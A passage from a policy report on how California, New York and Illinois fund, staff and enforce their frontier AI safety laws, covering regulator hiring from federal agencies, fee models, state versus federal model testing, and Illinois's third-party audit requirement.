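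Narayan argues that New York could also share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would not require new legislation, because the act broadly permits sending reports to "other governmental entities." Most states will never have a frontier AI office, so shared reports could warn them of dangers they would otherwise learn about from the news. But New York's public records exemption binds only New York, so a report sent to another state would come under that state's public records law. Companies might also write less in their summaries if they expected dozens of governments to read them.

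#### The attorney general's unit

On November 17, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit leads enforcement of the RAISE Act, proposes policies and gives technical help to investigators across the office. Its head is Cristy Phillips, a lawyer already in the office.

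ASSET will have to divide its attention between catastrophic risk and other harms, because it will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Cases under these laws have identifiable victims and familiar kinds of evidence. A case that a company broke its own safety framework could take months of technical work and might involve no injury, so a busy prosecutor may be tempted to postpone it.

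James's office also has a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. It publicized the portal in September, Spangler reported. The portal partly makes up for the whistleblower rules that New York dropped from the RAISE Act, but it cannot by itself protect workers from being fired for using it.

### Illinois

Illinois divides the work between its emergency management agency and its attorney general, and both receive companies' incident reports. The attorney general's lawyers can therefore spot a late or misleading report themselves, while their counterparts in California and New York largely depend on another agency to notice one. One risk is that each office will assume the other is doing the technical analysis.

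The emergency agency has some experience with technical supervision because it monitors safety at the state's nuclear power plants, whose owners pay fees toward that work. Nuclear specialists cannot simply switch to judging AI tests, but managers who have run such a program know how to hire experts, handle secret information and deal with a powerful industry that understands its machines better than the state does.

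Illinois also has more time to prepare, because its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. Until then, the attorney general can penalize a large developer for failing to report an incident, but probably not for violating its own framework. The state's first yearly report on incidents is due two years after California's, so Illinois will rely on the other two states, or on the companies, for most of its early public evidence.

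### Fees and general budgets

New York makes large developers pay for DIGIT. The department charges them "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the act, including overheads. The act does not specify how to measure those shares, and the choice of measure greatly affects what each developer pays. Suppose, for illustration, that DIGIT costs $4 million a year and four large developers have registered, with combined revenue of $100 billion.

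| Hypothetical developer | Yearly revenue | Fee if shares follow revenue | Fee if shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $2.4 million | $1 million |
| B | $30 billion | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| C | $9 billion | $360,000 | $1 million |
| D | $1 billion | $40,000 | $1 million |

Equal shares are simple but would cost developer D 0.1 percent of its revenue, 25 times the rate it would pay under the revenue method. But under the revenue method, if the department counted affiliates' revenue, as in the act's definition of a large company, a company that earned most of its money from advertising could owe far more than a rival that sold only AI.

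Because so few companies pay, one company's departure can raise the others' fees substantially. If developer A stopped operating in New York and the office's costs stayed the same, B's fee under the revenue method would rise from $1.2 million to $3 million. Companies of this size could still pay, but they might question every new post at an office they fund.

California pays for its SB 53 staff from the General Fund, so these posts compete for money with courts, prisons and health care. A subcommittee approved the posts at Cal OES and the Department of Justice by 2 to 1 in May 2026, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. The Office of Legislative Affairs' budget bulletin, *The Friday Wrap-Up*, relayed a warning from California's Legislative Analyst's Office that the state was still relying on reserves and borrowing despite strong revenues.

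New York's office is therefore safer in a recession, because the companies bear DIGIT's costs and cutting it would save taxpayers little. But legislators still control its spending, and states can divert money set aside for a particular purpose. California, for example, has a fund for consumer protection cases, filled with penalties from earlier cases. The state borrowed $130 million from it for the general budget in 2024–25 and another $150 million the next year. The Senate agenda projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million to $1.9 million in two years. The attorney general's staff for a different AI law, on identifying AI-generated content, depend on that fund.

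Fee funding could become a disadvantage if the threat came from Washington. A federal law that preempted the RAISE Act would probably end both the duties DIGIT administers and New York's right to charge the fee that funds them, so the office would lose its authority and its income together. California could keep paying its staff from the General Fund to study AI risks, advise the governor or help another agency, if legislators still wanted them. A state that hopes to preserve expertise through a hostile period in Washington might therefore benefit more from a small amount of general funding than from a larger fee.

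### Whether a legal duty creates capacity

State agencies may lack the staff or money to carry out the AI laws that legislators pass. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the California expert report behind SB 53, warned in CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state carried it out. StateScoop cites a November 2026 survey by the association of state chief information officers in which at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. The survey concerns governments' own use of AI, which is generally easier to oversee than a private company's unreleased models.

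California had already failed at a similar task. Assembly Bill 302, which Newsom signed in 2023, required the Department of Technology to inventory every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used or planned to use. The definition covered software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those about jobs, housing, health care and criminal justice. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported that none had such a system.

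Khari Johnson, a journalist who covered the result in 2025, pointed to systems that seemed to fit the definition. The corrections department used scores estimating how likely prisoners were to commit another crime. The state's unemployment agency had used software to score claims for signs of fraud. During the pandemic, the agency stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims, and the Legislative Analyst's Office later found that at least 600,000 of them were legitimate.

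The main fault was that the Department of Technology relied on agencies to classify their own systems. An agency could conclude that a score was only one factor and that an employee made the real decision, even though the law covered software that merely assisted. Agencies also had a reason not to list a system, since listing it would bring questions about its data, accuracy and risks. The law set no penalty for a wrong answer. The department accepted an implausible total of zero when it could have compared the replies with contracts, audits and press coverage, which would have turned up the unemployment software quickly.

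Frontier AI laws share the central weakness because a company first decides whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and the state usually sees only what the company concludes it must report. If Cal OES announces in January 2027 that it reviewed no incidents in 2026, readers will not know whether AI companies had a safe year, read the definition narrowly or failed to report an incident. The Hugging Face hack shows that a serious event can go uncounted even when everyone agrees on what happened.

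In other ways, the new laws have advantages over AB 302. A large developer risks a civil penalty if it hides a reportable incident, while state agencies faced no penalty under AB 302. California's whistleblower rules protect employees who come forward, and anyone can send a report through the Cal OES portal. The state also has only a handful of large developers to watch, instead of nearly 200 public bodies, and many of these developers publish long system cards that officials can compare with the confidential filings.

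Those checks work only if someone has time to make them. An official at Cal OES could read each new system card, follow news of AI incidents and write to a company whenever a publicly known event had no matching report. SB 53 would not oblige the company to answer, but an evasive reply could give the attorney general a reason to investigate. This work doesn't require a laboratory or a large budget, but it does require someone who knows the technology well enough to notice when something is missing. Because Cal OES has only two posts, it needs a person with that knowledge in each.

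## How states recruit AI expertise, and how much came from Washington

In the documented cases, a few senior technologists and consumer regulators moved from federal agencies to state jobs, mostly in California. None is known to have come from the US AI Safety Institute, and none joined an office that receives companies' reports under a frontier AI law. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, argues that layoffs in government and industry have given states access to "historic levels of human capital". The documented moves support only a small part of that claim.

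### Federal officials who took state jobs

Chris Given comes closest to making the move Siegel Singh had in mind. He spent most of the years from 2016 to 2024 at the US Digital Service, which sent technologists into federal agencies to improve their software. He then led the product team for Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free online tax filing system. After the Trump administration announced plans to end Direct File, Given began helping states continue it "in spirit", according to Sophia Fox-Sowell of StateScoop. He joined California's Government Operations Agency in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him director of the state's Department of Technology in 2026, at $224,880 a year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.29.2026*, 2026).

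Chris Given's department advises legislators on SB 53's definitions and also ran the state's failed inventory of high-risk automated systems. Siegel Singh notes that California surveyed its agencies for that inventory by sending two emails. Federal agencies received written guidance for a similar exercise, and many still left systems out at first. Given has worked across ten federal agencies, according to the California Department of Technology's *Chris Given* page, so he may know how to get better answers. But he has spent his career making public services easier to use, and testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes different skills.

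Vera Zakem moved to the same department even earlier, from the US Agency for International Development, where she was chief digital democracy and rights officer. Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced her appointment as chief technology innovation officer on February 13, 2025, 24 days after Trump took office (*Governor Newsom announces appointments*, 2025). California probably began recruiting her before most of the federal cuts.

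Ayushi Roy, whom Newsom named state chief technology officer in August 2026, had worked at 18F, a federal team that built software for other agencies, and on a technology fund at the White House budget office. But Roy left federal service in 2022, more than two years before the retrenchment, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 8.19.26* (2026).

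The best-known recruit is Rohit Chopra, who directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from 2021 to 2025. He then took a fellowship at Harvard and advised state attorneys general through an outside working group whose subjects, according to Mondaq, included AI harms to consumers. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom chose him to run California's new Business and Consumer Services Agency. The governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom appoints former federal regulator Rohit Chopra* (2026), presented the appointment as a response to the federal government's retreat from consumer protection. Chopra took office on July 1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Former CFPB Director Rohit Chopra Sworn in*. His agency covers financial services, real estate, alcohol and cannabis, among other businesses, and SB 53 gives it no role.

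New Jersey recruited from the same bureau. In July 2026 its attorney general announced that the governor would nominate Christopher Peterson, a former senior adviser at the CFPB, to direct the state's Division of Consumer Affairs, according to Orrick's *New Jersey names former CFPB senior advisor to lead consumer protection division* (2026). He too had another job in between, as a law professor.

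Consumer lawyers also made this move during Trump's first term. Legal Newsline reported that Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's attorney general, set up a unit resembling the CFPB and put Nick Smyth, a former CFPB enforcement attorney, in charge of it. CFPB lawyers can move to a state fairly easily because states have long employed people to enforce consumer law. But someone who designs tests of whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon has no obvious state job to take.

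### Where the AI Safety Institute's leaders went

Several of the institute's seven leaders in the spring of 2024 soon left for jobs outside government. Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director, is now head of beneficial deployments at the AI company Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* profile. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment on January 30, before the February plans for mass layoffs at NIST became public, so those layoffs can't explain her departure. Rob Reich, who had been on leave from Stanford, again gave it as his main appointment in a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025).

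Paul Christiano stayed, and there is no sign that the other three, Adam Russell, Mara Quintero Campbell and Mark Latonero, took state posts. Governors tend to announce only senior appointments, so a junior tester or an aide from the White House science office could have joined a state agency unnoticed. The true number of moves may therefore be higher than zero, but it is unlikely to be large because the federal layoffs mostly spared the people who tested models.

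New York's appointments also count against the claim. Marc Gilman, DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee, was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in Santa Barbara, California. Gilman also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler. StateScoop reports that Cristy Phillips, who leads the attorney general's ASSET unit, was previously special counsel in the same office's Economic Justice Division.

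Both backgrounds suit part of the work. Someone who has run a company's compliance program knows how firms document that they follow rules, and how documents with little substance can look thorough. But neither person seems to have tested frontier models, so both offices will need other people for that.

States have often filled AI jobs from within. Route Fifty's *Still early days for state chief AI officers* describes how Oklahoma and Texas chose existing technology officials as their chief AI officers, while Georgia added the role to another official's duties. These officers mostly oversee how their own governments use AI, and they know the agencies well. Promoting from within fills a post quickly but doesn't bring in anyone who has worked at an AI company or on a testing team.

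### Campaigns for laid-off federal workers

States advertised for former federal employees, and some hired many of them. New York opened its "You're Hired" campaign on March 3, 2025, to fill 7,000 vacancies (Axios, *States target fired federal workers in recruitment drives*, 2025). Within about three and a half weeks, the state had received more than 1,300 applications, interviewed more than 100 people and hired 28, according to Bay News 9 (2025). It had hired about one person for every 46 applications, although many candidates were probably still waiting for an answer.

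More than 800 former federal workers joined Pennsylvania's government in the year after Governor Shapiro signed an order to speed up their hiring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A similar effort in Hawaii drew hundreds of applications in its first weeks, according to PSHRA's *Operation Hire Hawaii Nets Hundreds of Applications* (2025).

These figures don't separate AI specialists from other workers, but they show that a state can hire federal workers quickly when it has suitable vacancies. New York and California had no frontier AI vacancies at the time, because neither DIGIT nor the two Cal OES posts existed yet. A federal AI specialist who resigned in February 2025 would have had to wait more than a year for either state to open a job in the field, and could have found work at a company in the meantime.

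### Technologists in enforcement offices

Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025) found at least six states hiring technologists for privacy enforcement during the federal retrenchment: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. Technologists help lawyers understand what a company's software does. Regulators were recruiting from the federal government, large technology companies and corporate legal departments, but the article does not give the number from each.

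The federal government may have influenced these state offices more as a model than as a source of staff. Oregon's officials copied the practice of employing in-house technologists after seeing it benefit the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission, which opened an Office of Technology in 2023. States can therefore keep this model even if the federal offices shrink and none of their staff move to state government.

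Technologists have already changed how states investigate companies. California's privacy agency used to concentrate on companies' published policies, but in cases against American Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, it examined how the companies had set up their systems to handle customers' privacy requests. An attorney general trying to prove that an AI company broke its own safety framework would need similar help, because much of the evidence would be in test records and computer logs. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice said a technologist can also tell lawyers whether their demands on a company are technically feasible.

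Experience with privacy cases only partly carries over to AI, because an expert on tracking software may never have tested an AI model. Funding also varies. Some states have set aside money for technologists, while others pay for them from already tight enforcement budgets. States can stretch this money by sharing staff. In April 2025, seven state attorneys general and California's privacy agency agreed to pool information, staff and other resources for privacy enforcement. A similar agreement on frontier AI could let Illinois use a specialist New York employs.

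### Fellows, working groups and advocates

States also borrow expertise from fellows, professors and advocacy groups, who may help for a few months and then leave, taking most of the knowledge with them. A state keeps expertise when it has permanent posts for specialists and when those specialists leave behind records, procedures and test software that their successors can use.

California's main science fellowship brings fifteen people with doctorates to Sacramento each year, according to the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), the nonprofit that runs it. After a month of training, they spend the rest of the year as full-time staff in the legislature or the executive branch. California Government Code § 18599.5 (2023) excludes them from the state civil service, so the fellowship does not itself lead to a permanent job.

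Over half of the program's participants continue in public service careers, according to BriefGlance's *California Taps Top Scientist to Guide State Through Climate Crisis*, which reprints a press release. That would be at least eight people a year across all the sciences, some of whom may work for other governments. At least a dozen other states, including New York, have similar programs.

A smaller program places students from four University of California campuses in the Department of Technology and other state agencies. CITRIS's *Shaping California's Digital Future* describes a five-month program in 2026. A student can build a useful tool in that time but will rarely follow a regulatory case from start to finish.

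Many people seem to want this kind of work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports nearly three times as many applications for its AI safety fellowship as New York's whole campaign received in its first weeks. But applying for a policy fellowship takes less commitment than moving to Sacramento for a civil service job, and the number of applicants is weak evidence of how many could evaluate a frontier model.

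California has also tried training people it already employs. The first Governor's Innovation Fellows were 21 state workers from 15 departments, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation. The program focused on government efficiency, but Cal OES could use the same method to teach AI evaluation to an analyst at its cybersecurity center, who would already have a permanent post to return to.

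Expert working groups give a state access to people it could not hire. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, helped lead the group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In January 2026 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. According to Anthropic, he then left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations.

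Any state official can still use the report Cuéllar helped write. But he can no longer give California independent advice on carrying out SB 53, because his current employer has to file documents under that law. Kelly made a similar move from the federal institute. When governments rely on experts who have other careers, some of those experts will end up at companies those governments regulate.

Nonprofits mainly help earlier in the process, when legislators are drafting bills. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticized SB 53 as too weak, started a program to support AI legislation in all 50 states. In its announcement, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* (Rocco), the group promised a dozen new staff but began by hiring for two jobs. A dozen would be about one person for every four states, and some will work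 on communications and operations.

The team will start by tracking new bills and offering policy expertise to lawmakers, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. This could matter a good deal to a legislator who has few staff and no one who follows AI. The group's president, Brad Carson, argued that industry was already "investing heavily and moving fast" in the states, so legislators who turn down the help may hear mostly from company lobbyists.

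However, an advocacy group has its own goals and will help most with bills it likes. It also has no right to read the confidential reports that companies send to Cal OES or DIGIT. CCST runs a Legislative Academy on AI to help legislators learn to judge such advice for themselves. Omidyar Network describes the academy as part of a wider initiative that began in 2024 with money from private donors, so even this training depends partly on philanthropy.

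### Pay, job titles and delays

The Federation of American Scientists memo *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity* attributes the public sector's particularly acute shortage of technology staff to lower salaries and smaller budgets. It proposes $55 million in federal grants over three years for ten state or local projects, with some of the money going to recruit and retain AI professionals.

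California, however, pays some senior leaders more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which is a little under $200,000. Given's salary is $224,880, Roy's is $214,692 and Chopra's is $254,450. But these salaries go to a few appointed leaders, whom Newsom's successor can generally replace. Below that level, states compete with AI companies that often advertise research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, excluding shares.

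Job classifications can also make it hard to hire AI experts. A civil service usually ties each post to an approved title with fixed qualifications and a pay range. If no title fits a person who evaluates AI models, the manager may have to advertise for an information technology specialist and hope the right people apply, or ask for a new title and wait. The US Digital Service and the CFPB partly solved this problem with skills-based hiring, which judges candidates on whether they can do the work instead of on formal credentials. According to Siegel Singh, these federal programs brought in skilled people at less than half the recruiting cost of private companies. States could copy the method without hiring anyone from Washington.

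Even high-priority posts can take months to fill. New York announced DIGIT's first full-time hire nine months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. California's previous chief technology officer stepped down in April 2026, and Newsom named Roy to the post in August. Companies can make offers within weeks, so states may lose candidates who have several offers.

Moving is another obstacle for federal workers. NIST's headquarters are in Maryland, and most people who work there would have to relocate to take a job in California or Illinois. Chopra was living in Washington when Newsom appointed him, but fewer people will cross the country for a mid-level job. Pennsylvania could recruit more easily because thousands of the federal workers who lost or left their jobs already lived there.

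Pensions can also discourage a move. Federal and California state employees generally need five years of service to qualify for a pension. Someone who spent three years at NIST and then three at Cal OES could qualify for neither pension.

### Six ten-month posts for $450,000

*New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building ‘AI Resilience Cohorts’* (Soto and Downing, 2026), also written for FAS, proposes a way around some of these obstacles. A state would place six early-career technologists in its agencies for ten months. Each would receive $65,000, or $390,000 for the group, and running the program would cost another $60,000. They would work as contractors or temporary employees, so agencies would not have to wait for new civil service titles. Soto and Downing chose New Jersey and Virginia because both have new governors who could start the program without new budget legislation.

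A payment of $65,000 for ten months equals $78,000 a year. New Jersey's comparable entry-level salaries run from $53,807 to $61,510, and Virginia's start near $44,192. The technologists would get no benefits and would have to buy their own health insurance, which offsets part of the difference. A federal recruit with a master's degree often starts at about $70,000 in Washington, with benefits. The proposed pay is therefore competitive for beginners who want to work in government, but the AI companies' $300,000 is nearly four times the annualized payment.

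The total cost of a post, including overheads, gives a fairer comparison of what each government is prepared to spend.

| Type of post | Approximate cost per person per year |
|---|---|
| Early-career placement (Soto and Downing), including administration | $90,000 |
| Outside technology consultant (Soto and Downing) | $150,000 to $200,000 or more |
| California Department of Justice post under SB 53, first-year request | $275,000 |
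| Cal OES post under SB 53, request | $309,000 |
| Technical employee of a federal testing center, IFP's estimate | $350,000 |

The California figures are each budget request divided by its number of posts, so they may include equipment and outside contracts as well as salaries. Even so, the amounts California requested per post were much closer to IFP's federal estimate than to the cost of a placement. The state might be able to afford an experienced specialist for Cal OES if its personnel rules allow it.

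The money for the cohorts would come from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a federal law that funds job training. Governors can reserve up to 15 percent of the main part of their state's allocation for statewide projects, or about $13 million in New Jersey and $6 million in Virginia on 2023 figures. Soto and Downing calculate that $450,000 is 0.5 percent of New Jersey's allocation and 1 percent of Virginia's. It is about 3.5 and 7 percent of the reserves, which are the part governors can direct. Either state could still afford it, although Soto and Downing acknowledge that no state has yet used the reserve for a fellowship.

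Federal money is an awkward choice for a state that wants to be a refuge from federal retrenchment. Congress could reduce the program for reasons unrelated to AI, and the state would then have to fund the cohort itself or let it end. The FAS grant proposal has the same weakness. Either might work as a start, if the state legislature took over the cost before the federal government withdrew its funding.

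Soto and Downing designed the ten-month term to leave two months for evaluating the technologists and offering the best of them permanent jobs. A technologist who accepted a New Jersey post at the top of the entry-level range would go from $6,500 a month to about $5,100 but gain benefits and job security. Soto and Downing also want states to create permanent junior technologist jobs, because otherwise there would be no positions to offer them.

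Soto and Downing's placements would mostly help states use AI safely in their own services. Someone placed in a frontier AI office would see about three rounds of companies' quarterly risk summaries, barely enough to notice if they were getting vaguer. In New York, DIGIT would first have to authorize a temporary worker to read them. Instead of six beginners, a state could use $450,000 to pay for one post for nearly a year and a half, at the rate California requested for Cal OES. The beginners would be more useful for a task such as redoing California's inventory of automated systems, which requires many people to ask many agencies simple questions. An office that must judge whether to believe a company's safety tests would probably do better with one experienced specialist.

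## Testing and auditing AI models without the federal government

A specialist in a state office can read a company's account of its safety tests but can't verify it from the account alone. Suppose a developer reports at release that a new model gives novices no real help in growing a dangerous virus. To check this independently, a state would need access to the model, people who can design the test and grade the results, computing power and, in some fields, secret information. States can get some of these themselves but depend on companies or the federal government for the rest.

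### What a state can get for itself

None of the three frontier laws gives officials a right to test a model, before or after release. Once a model is on sale, a state can buy access like any other customer, but it gets the version with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. If that version refuses to discuss a virus, the evaluator learns only that the safeguard worked on that attempt, not what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguard or stole the weights. Developers often give federal testers access to versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which avoids this problem. A state would need the developer's consent or a new law to get the same access.

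Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are an exception. State staff could remove the safeguards and test the models without them. But they could do this only after publication, when nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

People are easier to find, at least for some tests. A common way to test the virus claim is to give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and have biologists grade both groups' work. A state university has biologists and plenty of novices. It is harder to find someone who can tell whether the trial made the model look weaker than it is, but a state could hire that person on contract from a testing organization such as METR.

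California's SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. The consortium must report by January 1, 2027, on the cluster's estimated cost and possible sources of funding. But SB 53 provided no money for the cluster, and even the planning requirement takes effect only once a budget or another law funds it. Legislators would then have to find money for the computers in a budget that already relies on reserves and borrowing.

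CalCompute would probably help less with testing than its inclusion in a safety law suggests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers they control and are unlikely to copy the weights to a state cluster. Evaluators of those models pay to use the companies' services and need few machines of their own. The cluster would be more useful for testing open-weight models and for university research on better test methods.

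States cannot buy classified information or obtain it by passing a law. Someone who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to know the right answers, and federal law tightly restricts who may know them. Someone who tests a model's hacking skills might need details of software flaws that only intelligence agencies have found. The federal government gives security clearances to some state officials, mostly for counterterrorism and emergency work, but it decides who gets one and what they may see.

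### Federal testing after Mythos

The federal government kept its ability to test models, and by some measures expanded it. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, its successor, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

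By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. None of the state offices has a program like this.

Anthropic's choice to restrict the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 showed how much the arrangement depended on companies' goodwill. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said the administration was considering an executive order on models with serious security implications. CSIS quotes him as saying the public would get such models only "after they've been proven safe".

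Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, does not require that proof. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory license or approval. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which industry representatives said would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

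The order covers models based on their hacking ability, so it might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points to other weaknesses: major developers could decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order relies on existing budgets. The briefing also notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

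All this counts against the idea that states are a refuge for model testing. The federal government kept that capacity, and the states have not rebuilt it. The states preserve something closer to the reporting duty in Biden's revoked order, a legal right to information that companies might prefer to keep private. CAISI can learn far more about a model than Cal OES or DIGIT can, but only if the developer agrees.

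Little of what CAISI learns is likely to reach the states. The June order lets agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers, but does not mention sharing them with state governments. It does tell the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities get AI tools for cyber defense, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A state might therefore get access to a powerful model before seeing any federal test results for it.

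If a later administration closed CAISI, a state that wanted to take over its work would have to negotiate its own agreements with the companies, because the existing ones are with a federal agency. California could ask for such agreements now. But a company that submits a model to CAISI gets advice from people with access to classified knowledge, and California's emergency agency, with two AI posts, has much less to offer in return.

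### Why California and New York dropped outside checks

A state that cannot test models itself could require companies to pay an outside party to test them, or to check that the companies ran the tests they promised. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), California and New York both included such a requirement in their bills and later removed it, New York after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

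Industry opposition is the best-documented reason, but opponents also had a practical argument. When Illinois considered requiring audits, the technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the requirement premature because the field had no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. The law firm Cooley (2026), which advises technology companies, warns that audits also carry legal risks for companies, because the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

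Legislators elsewhere also disagreed about whether to require outside checks. CSIS found that Michigan's pending bill would require one, while the Massachusetts bill would require only disclosure. The text of the European Union's AI Act does not require outside evaluations.

Illinois kept its audit requirement, perhaps because the industry was no longer united. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the trade groups opposed it. The state also delayed the requirement until 2028 and limited what auditors have to judge, which made it easier for developers to accept.

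### How the Illinois audit works

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before this requirement applies. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029, and the requirement applies to it from April 1.

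The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists.

These rules still give auditors a reason to be lenient, because the companies they audit decide whether to rehire them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outside assessment should work, devotes an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay and to the alternatives. Illinois could have had a state office choose the auditor and bill the company, much as it charges developers for the cost of administering the act.

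The text published by the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to one section of the act, although Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole act. That section covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, but an auditor would still look at incidents indirectly, because the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

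Suppose a company commits in its framework to finish its tests for biological weapons risks before every release. In spring 2028, the auditor compares the test records with the release dates and finds that the company released one updated model two days before the tests ended. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The act does not specify whether these materials include the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the tests might need the company's cooperation. The company can also require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes, which would make a disputed finding harder to defend.

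The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and any recommendations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have real power to carry it out. The lead auditor signs the report, which must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had.

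If the company receives the report on June 1, it has until July 1 to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

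State officials therefore receive no more of the report than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, so legislators seem to have expected that it sometimes would. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit. But if the company had blacked out the passage on the late biological tests, the attorney general might not know there was a reason to sue.

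The version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage set the same civil penalties for skipping the audit as for the act's other main violations. Companies also can't substitute CAISI's tests for the audit. As Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, a federal regime can replace the state's rules only if it also requires independent audits, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary.

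### Whether enough auditors exist

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established rulebook, but frontier AI has no equivalent. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists skills and access to information among the market's main problems.

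Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the Illinois bill, expects that companies could use the Big Four accounting firms as auditors: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, he also names a coalition of small research groups that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI. Accountants know how to examine internal controls and can probably tell when a safety officer has no authority. The research groups are better placed to notice that a company ran its biological tests on a weaker version of the model than the one it released.

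Audits would not require many people. If six developers each needed four technical specialists for three months, the work would total 72 person-months, or six people working full time for a year. Finding six such people is possible, but CAISI, the state offices and the developers are all trying to hire from the same small group. An auditor who used to work for the developer being audited, or hopes to, would also have a conflict of interest that a ban on financial interests might not cover.

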